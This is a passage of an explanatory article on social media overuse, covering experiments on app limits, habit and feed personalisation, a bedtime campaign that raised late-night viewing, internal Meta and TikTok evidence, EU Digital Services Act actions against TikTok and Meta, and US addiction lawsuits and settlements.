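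Participants correctly predicted that they would still be using the apps less after the payments ended. But they hardly cut down in the three weeks before the payments began, even though doing so would have made the paid period easier. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know app use is habit-forming but give this little thought when deciding how long to spend on the apps.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave 60% of participants, chosen in a separate random draw, a tool for setting daily limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day, and Phone Dashboard closed an app when its time ran out. Some people could override a limit immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others could not override it. Participants did not have to set limits and were not paid for doing so.

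Of the people given the tool, 89% set a limit that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks. Having the tool reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. About half of that time moved to other apps on the phone.

The researchers also had participants choose between keeping the tool for three more weeks and receiving various sums of money, with a small chance that one of the choices would count. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the tool, and 58% gave up at least some money. This willingness to pay for limits, described earlier as a measure of autonomy, suggests that many people knew they had a problem. They may still have underestimated it, since people with neither payments nor limits used the apps about 4% more than they had just predicted, even though the researchers had reminded them of their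 recent use.

Both treatments, payments and limits, brought phone use closer to what people said they wanted. At the start, those who thought they used their phones too much wanted to cut down by 34% on average. Across all participants, the desired cut shrank by about 9 percentage points with payments and 5 with limits.

### From 16% to 31%

Allcott and colleagues used a model to estimate how much use would disappear in the long run if nobody had self-control problems. In the model, people use the apps more if they value them more, have used them more in the past, or feel more temptation. Temptation affects what people choose in the moment but not what they wanted beforehand. The researchers assumed that the limit tool removed all temptation, so they treated the reduction in use over the first three weeks, 24.3 minutes a day, as the direct effect of temptation.

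Habit then adds to this direct effect. Going by the payment results, an extra minute of use a day for three weeks leads to another 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three after that, and so on. These amounts add up to about 0.49. The researchers' equation for long-run use can therefore be simplified to:

Unwanted use = D ÷ (1 − h)

D is the direct effect of temptation, and h is the extra use that habit adds for each minute of steady past use. With D = 24.3 and h = 0.49, unwanted use is about 48 minutes a day, or 31% of the 153-minute average.

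Only about half of that figure comes directly from the effect of the limits. The model predicts that use should have kept falling as people with limits lost the habit. On the published parameters, the reduction should have reached about 41 minutes a day in the last three weeks, but it had shrunk to 19 minutes by the final week. The researchers suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habit responds differently to payments and limits.

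The experiment alone therefore supports an estimate of about 16%, while the 31% estimate also depends on the model. The true figure could be higher than 31%, because many participants could override their limits, so the tool probably left some temptation in place. Most of the paper's alternative calculations gave larger effects, as did adjusting the sample to resemble the US population.

Individuals also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction*, a 2026 review of the evidence by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, estimates overuse at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A strict limit for everyone would interfere with many people who have little or no difficulty stopping.

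The experiment's timing and design make it uncertain how far the estimate applies today. The experiment took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when people had more free time, and before short videos spread across most platforms. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal. Only 5% of the people who took the first survey already used an app to limit their phone use, so an optional tool in a settings menu would probably have had a smaller effect.

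### Delays, guilt and the word "addiction"

A strict limit gets in the way when someone has a good reason to stay, but a limit that can be cancelled immediately offers little protection. Apple's and Google's built-in tools generally let users override a limit at once. Allcott and colleagues are now studying this trade-off with two other economists, using the different versions of their tool. The tool's delays are based on the idea that temptation may fade quickly. People who have to wait two minutes for more Instagram are deciding about the near future rather than the next second, so their choice may be closer to what they wanted in advance.

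Self-control problems of this kind are not a medical diagnosis. The main American manual of mental disorders recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Gunschera and colleagues (2026) looked for established signs of addiction in two experiments that measured how much effort people would make for a reward. In the first, 95 people showed no more "wanting" for TikTok than for Netflix. In the second, which had 235 participants, wanting did not differ between groups with different levels of self-reported TikTok addiction.

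Some of those self-descriptions may reflect TikTok's reputation. Wirz, Nguyen and Möri (2026), in *Binge-watching on TikTok vs Netflix*, surveyed 415 people and found that watching many short videos was associated with more negative self-evaluations and less recovery from daily stress than watching long ones. They had expected harsher self-evaluations partly because TikTok is seen as harmful in public debate, while Netflix promotes binge-watching as a pleasure. Because the survey compares video formats, it cannot show whether the format, the feed or the reputation caused the difference. Guilt is less likely to distort the phone experiment's main estimate, which is based on recorded behaviour, although it might also lead people to set limits.

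### Users who would prefer an app not to exist

People can overuse an app and still be better off with it overall. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to Americans. Such estimates typically come from asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up the platform.

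That question assumes that everyone else stays. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption can badly overstate the benefit, because a popular product may make life worse for people who don't use it. A student who doesn't use Instagram may miss invitations and jokes that everyone else has seen. The table shows a hypothetical student's well-being in three situations, measured in dollars relative to a world without the app.

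| Situation | Student's well-being |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including the student | −$10 |
| Everyone except the student uses it | −$50 |

This student would have to be paid $40 to quit the app while others stayed on it. The usual method would count that as a $40 benefit. Yet the student would pay up to $10 to have everyone, themselves included, off the app. Staying makes sense while others stay, even though the app makes the student worse off.

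Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments with college students in which choices about TikTok and Instagram had real financial consequences. Both platforms had positive value by the usual measure but negative value once the researchers accounted for effects on non-users. In their 2023 working paper, they reported that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

Neither the time people spend on a platform nor the amount they would have to be paid to leave it is therefore reliable evidence that they benefit. Several measures of autonomy would also miss the problem. The invented student might open Instagram for exactly the planned 20 minutes, enjoy the posts and have no use for a time limit, but still be unable to have the whole group leave, because no individual can make that choice.

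The result may not apply to older adults, whose social lives may depend less on these apps. It also concerns social pressure rather than ranking, since a chronological feed that all of a student's friends used could create the same trap. The two problems may reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues point out that if one person's overuse makes an app more attractive to others, or makes staying away harder, temptation spreads between users. Their 31% estimate does not include this effect.

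### Switching off personalisation

The payments and limits in the phone experiment applied to whole apps, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effects of notifications, autoplay, friends' messages or having a phone within reach. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires changing only the feed.

In *For you vs. for everyone*, Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter (2025) studied 88 TikTok users, who spent a week on their normal feed and then a week on a less personalised one. TikTok introduced the less personalised feed to comply with EU law and, according to Tubefilter (2023), had no plans to offer it elsewhere. The researchers surveyed participants daily about their experiences and used screenshots to record their actual use.

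In the second week, people opened TikTok less often and spent less time on it. They also felt more in control and enjoyed it less. Autoplay and scrolling were the same in both weeks, so neither can easily explain the change. However, everyone had the normal feed first, and no group kept it for both weeks, so some of the fall could come from a busier second week or from filling in a daily survey about TikTok.

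It is hard to judge whether people were better off with more control and less enjoyment. They may have felt more in control because dull videos are easier to stop watching. Losing the personalised feed was a gain if it had mainly been a temptation they wished they didn't have, but they gave up something of value if it had mainly found videos they were glad to have seen. Dekker and colleagues call reducing personalisation a promising but currently limited approach. One way to settle the question would be to let participants try both feeds and then choose which to keep for the next month.

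*What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025), a larger experiment with 612 people in the EU, gives similar results on control. One group switched off personalisation for two weeks while a control group used TikTok as normal, according to a conference programme (SIPS, 2025). Switching it off reduced problematic use, and people also felt that the algorithm responded less to their preferences. It had no measurable effect on mental health or affective polarization. Because there was a control group, a busier second week is unlikely to explain the reduction, but participants knew which feed they had, and that may have influenced their answers about problematic use.

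Deactivation experiments, in which people stop using an app, can help separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of the app itself. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes a field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The researchers paid some participants to turn off personalisation and others to stop using Douyin, both for four weeks. Afterwards, the first group used Douyin less than a control group, felt more efficient at work or study, and viewed the app more negatively. The group that had stopped using Douyin showed no significant change in later use and reported worse mental health.

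A month of abstinence may therefore change people's behaviour less than a month with a less appealing feed. This differs from the phone experiment, in which people who had cut down continued to use the apps less. One possible reason is that people learned from seeing Douyin without personalisation how much of its appeal came from the recommendations. Another is that the recommender had less data about them when they returned.

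*Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, by Gao, Gao and colleagues, describes a later Douyin experiment planned for December 2024 to January 2025. Participants would rate whether the quality of the recommendations had declined after the first month, and their answers could help separate these explanations. One group would have to log out and use Douyin as guests, which removes more than personalisation because guests also lose the usual access to their accounts and contacts.

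All these experiments concern personalisation rather than engagement-based ranking as a whole. An app that stops personalising its feed still has to choose which videos to show, and may choose ones that are popular overall.

### A bedtime campaign that increased use

A recommender can also learn from a campaign that asks people to use the app less. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed such a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign, and the researchers compared 100,000 of them with 100,000 other users.

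Between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a fixed bonus to the ranking scores of the reminder videos for people in the campaign group. The bonus ended for each person once one reminder had appeared in their feed, so the campaign directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user received in a day. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

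The table shows the average effects across everyone assigned to the campaign, whether or not they received a reminder.

| | Campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | Still +3.6% in the eighth week |
| All use of the app | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no detectable effect |

People who never opened the app during those hours showed no change. Time spent on live streams, which the campaign did not promote, also did not change. Both results support the conclusion that the reminders caused the increase.

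Luo and colleagues attribute the result to the recommender's incomplete information about users' tastes. If the software underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it rarely shows them celebrity videos and so collects little data to correct the estimate. The campaign forced the software to show one, and when people responded well, it could revise its estimate and choose more appealing videos from then on.

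The feeds changed in a way that fits this explanation. Types of video that had often appeared alongside celebrity content gained the largest share of recommendations. Games, for instance, rose from 3.9% to about 4.1%, while the share of videos about books fell. These shifts continued for eight weeks after the bonus ended. People also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category, which suggests that it was matching videos to viewers better.

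Random assignment shows that the campaign increased use, but not that the recommender's learning caused the increase. Celebrity entertainment gained less than games, although the recommender should have learned most about celebrities from the campaign. Luo and colleagues expected celebrity recommendations to change most for people who had previously received a moderate number of them. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

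Habit is another possible explanation. A friendly celebrity video might keep people up later for a week, and some might continue after that. If people prefer games and cartoons at 3 a.m., the mix of videos would change even if the recommender had learned nothing new about their tastes. Luo and colleagues reply that habit should repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape exposure across 38 categories. A platform could test this directly by preventing the recommender from learning from the reminders for a random half of the people who receive them.

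The extra viewing also does not necessarily mean that people lost control, because some of it may have come from videos they liked better. Asking a sample of users each evening when they planned to go to bed would have shown how much of the increase was time they had planned to spend asleep.

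## Company records, regulators and courts

Luo, Yao and Zhang could follow the bedtime campaign's effects for eight weeks because the platform had assigned users at random and recorded what they watched. Platforms routinely run such tests and keep most results private. Company data avoid several problems of outside research because the logs cover phone apps, which browser extensions can't reach, and the tests can include millions of people and last for months.

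The public sees internal company documents mainly through leaks and lawsuits, after someone else has selected them. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares what Meta and TikTok tell EU regulators with internal documents from US lawsuits. Chapman and Steinberg warn that the documents released so far mostly support the plaintiffs, and that the companies say they have not had a full chance to present other evidence. Many of the documents are undated, and some predate the companies' current safety features.

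Figures cited in court can also be missing their original context. According to one plaintiffs' expert, about 13% of TikTok's US users under 18, or nearly 9 million people, spent more than 3.5 hours a day on the app. That implies about 69 million users under 18, almost as many as all the children in the country, including babies. Another expert reported that 10 million people spent more than six hours a day on the app. That figure was probably worldwide, because TikTok called six hours the 99th percentile, and 10 million is 1% of a billion users. Chapman and Steinberg presume that these 10 million were also US minors, but the group above six hours can't be larger than the group above 3.5.

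### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and shares among friends. Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021. In the company's points system, a like counted for 1, a reaction or a reshare without text for 5, and a substantial comment or reshare for 30. A post with 10 likes and 10 substantial comments would therefore earn 310 points, more than twice the 130 earned by a post with 100 likes and one such comment.

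Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage in response to the ranking change. One Polish party estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. The estimate has no comparison group, but it concerns how people who post adapt when the ranking changes for everyone, which experiments on individual users cannot measure.

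Staff also examined one part of the formula, a prediction of how much other people would reshare and discuss a post after the viewer shared it. In early tests, removing this prediction for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. According to the documents, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend it to other topics if that reduced engagement. A Facebook vice-president told the newspaper that people would exploit any such system, and that the company had a team to limit the damage.

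These tests are more specific than the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, which removed Facebook's demotions along with its engagement predictions. They suggest that at least one engagement prediction helped falsehoods spread. However, the size of the effect remains uncertain because the evidence is a newspaper account of the tests, without their full methods and margins of error.

### Ranking by survey answers and quality

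A platform can also ask some users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict the answers, and add that prediction to the ranking score. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the public evidence on such methods in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), after a workshop with experts from companies and universities. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back, but also that adding survey answers or signs of quality can keep more of them.

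Changes in ranking could affect how often users reported experiences such as harassment, but they seldom changed satisfaction, well-being or polarization enough for a typical test to detect. The evidence on how better feeds affect retention may be too favourable, because companies have little reason to publish tests in which a better feed drove users away.

### Meta's surveys and its deactivation study

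In 2021, Meta asked Instagram users about bad experiences in the previous week. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that 13% of respondents under 16 had received unwanted sexual advances, and more than a fifth felt worse about themselves after seeing other people's posts. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who worked on the survey as a consultant, argued that the company's published figures on rule-breaking content concealed how common such experiences were.

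Meta replied that surveys of users' perceptions and counts of rule-breaking content measure different things. That is correct, and the two can differ widely even when both are accurate. Suppose one view in 2,000 is of a bullying post, and a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week. If bullying posts are spread evenly, this prevalence of 0.05% gives the teenager a 39% chance (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one in a given week. The survey is weak evidence about ranking, though, because unwanted advances can arrive by private message.

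Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes court filings by US school districts about a second piece of Meta's research. According to the filings, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week in 2020, and these people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts allege that Meta then ended the project and blamed the "existing media narrative" for the result. Meta says it stopped the study because the methods were flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*, which also reports that one employee privately defended the evidence.

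Meta's objection is plausible, since people who quit know they have quit and may expect to feel better, but it doesn't justify keeping the result private. The academic project with Meta around the 2020 election gives a rough idea of the likely effect size. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 SD on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only one week. Quitting also removes messages, notifications and friends' posts, so neither study isolates the effect of ranking.

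### Screen-time tools with a ceiling

The court documents contain better evidence on autonomy, because they include tests of tools that TikTok offers to help people control their use. Chapman and Steinberg report how many users had each tool switched on between January 2024 and January 2025:

| TikTok tool | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Daily screen-time reminder, on by default since 2023 | 77–91% |
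| Screen-time breaks | About 1.5% |
| Sleep reminders | 0.7–1.8% |

People may be unhappy with their use of a platform and still not take up its tools for managing their time. In TikTok's research, between 20% and 59% of users wanted more of these tools, and only 37% knew that they existed. One plaintiffs' expert counted seven steps to change the settings. A tool with high take-up can also be ineffective. In an internal study of videos that encouraged users to take a break, 91% of users watched for less than five seconds.

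TikTok's leadership also limited how well the tools could work. According to a message quoted in Kentucky's lawsuit, the company could accept a 5% drop in time spent among groups such as minors and excessive users. Chapman and Steinberg calculate that this allowed a cut of about 12 minutes a day for the heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17, who spent more than four hours a day on the app. An employee warned that a larger fall could reduce advertising revenue.

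The limit tool in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment cut use by 16%, more than three times the largest reduction TikTok would accept. The participants were adult volunteers using several apps, so the tool might have reduced use less among teenagers on TikTok. Still, a company that sets such a maximum could reject a tool because it effectively reduces use.

It is less clear whether the ceiling held. A plaintiffs' expert put the tools' measured effect on minors' daily use at about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. That is roughly 4–6% of four hours' daily use, but 10 minutes is nearly 10% for the average user under 15, who spent 1.74 hours a day on TikTok.

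Meta estimated in an internal presentation that 11.7% of US teenagers on Instagram, about 1.5 million people, showed at least one sign of "problematic use" late at night, such as repeated short sessions or frequent checks of notifications. These signs are indirect, since a teenager who opens the app several times after midnight may be talking to a friend. In the same presentation, Meta attributed a third of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. to a notification, so the feed's ranking was not the only reason they opened the app.

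### Duties under EU law

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their own services every year for four kinds of "systemic risk": illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to public health and minors, including their physical and mental well-being. Disinformation falls mainly under civic discourse and elections, and compulsive use falls under health. Article 35 requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify.

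Platforms choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation. However, Amarasinghe and colleagues explain that since the EU incorporated the code into the Digital Services Act's framework in February 2025, regulators can treat compliance with it as evidence that a platform has met its duties under the act. They also cite an analysis of platforms' transparency reports in which 68% of actions against disinformation were reported without any measure of their outcome.

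In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) argues that TikTok's 2025 risk assessment has a similar weakness. TikTok acknowledges that a series of similar videos can harm well-being even if each video obeys its rules, and it uses software to spread such videos out. It rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium afterwards. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites the number of rule-breaking videos it removed. As Isola points out, those removals don't show whether users still receive a series of permitted videos on the same theme.

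Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Article 27(3) requires this option to be "directly and easily accessible" where people view the feed, according to a complaint against Meta by the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025). On TikTok, people who switch off personalisation see locally relevant and globally popular videos, and posts from accounts they follow appear in chronological order, according to TikTok (2023). The digital rights network EDRi (2026) alleges in a complaint that YouTube makes its feed without profiling hard to find.

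There seems to be no public count of how many people use these feeds. The number is probably small, since Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use ranking controls. But low use would be weak evidence that people prefer personalisation, given how much the default mattered for TikTok's screen-time tools.

Article 40 gives researchers a way to obtain platform data to study these risks. Access has been limited so far. In the survey of misleading posts on six platforms, only LinkedIn supplied random samples. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that independent evidence can still have legal force, because a platform that disregards credible findings about its risks may be failing in its duty to assess those risks.

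### The Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, announced preliminary findings against TikTok on February 6, 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and that users could too easily dismiss its time-management tools. The Commission cited TikTok's internal data and documents, scientific research and interviews with experts. It had not yet published the full findings when Verfassungsblog (2026) discussed the case in March, so outsiders could not check how it had weighed that evidence.

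The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Independent evidence for disabling infinite scroll is thin. In the small laboratory experiment on TikTok's interface, pausing the scroll made no significant difference to people's sense of control, although stopping autoplay did.

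On November 6, the European Commission issued a separate preliminary finding about TikTok's ranking itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objected that the more people interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. Officials called the finding the first direct EU challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, according to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*.

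The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). Dropping viewing time would remove the signal that users find hardest to avoid giving, but it could make likes and comments more important. X's experience with replies suggests that ranking by explicit reactions can reward provocation.

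The Commission also considers the "Not Interested" button ineffective at reducing harmful recommendations. Pressing it cut cooking videos by 84% for Kaplan and colleagues' test accounts, but someone in distress may keep watching harmful videos instead of pressing it. TikTok's logs would provide better evidence of how often real users receive several harmful videos in a row, and whether that changes after they press the button.

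TikTok said the November findings were "fundamentally inaccurate". It can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue. The duties concern how well a platform assesses and reduces risk, so the Commission does not have to prove that the feed injured a particular person. It still has to distinguish harmful design from design that people simply enjoy. The law firm Slaughter and May puts this problem at the centre of the February case in *TikTok's "Addictive Design" Provisionally Found to Be a Breach of the DSA* (2026). In July, the Commission also accused Meta's Facebook and Instagram of addictive design, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

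### The US trials

American plaintiffs are seeking to hold companies liable for specific harms. Hundreds of cases are pending, many over harm to minors. In January 2026, Snap and TikTok settled the first case against them in a group of California lawsuits just before trial, so no jury decided whether those claims were true.

On March 25, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The plaintiff said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and the jury awarded $6 million in damages. The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict, as reported in Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies have appealed, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

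In a California civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and nine of 12 jurors can decide the verdict. A jury can consider one person's history in far more detail than researchers can in an experiment. But its verdict doesn't measure how often the same design harms other people, or how much of the harm came from ranking rather than autoplay or notifications.

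In the largest case, 29 states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had deliberately designed features that addict children and hidden the harm. The federal trial began in Oakland in August 2026, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record on child safety in court. About a week into the trial, before any verdict, Meta agreed to settle claims by 47 states for $17 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The amount is up to $16.8 billion according to court records, or about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*).

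Meta also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, pauses during use, and no push notifications during weekday school hours. Other measures include age checks, limits on visible like counts, and controls on harmful content. The cap resembles the strictest version of the limit tool in the phone experiment, except that children would not choose it. Most of these measures do not change the ranking formula. The settlement ended the trial before Zuckerberg could testify, so the jury never ruled on the states' claim that Meta had deceived the public.
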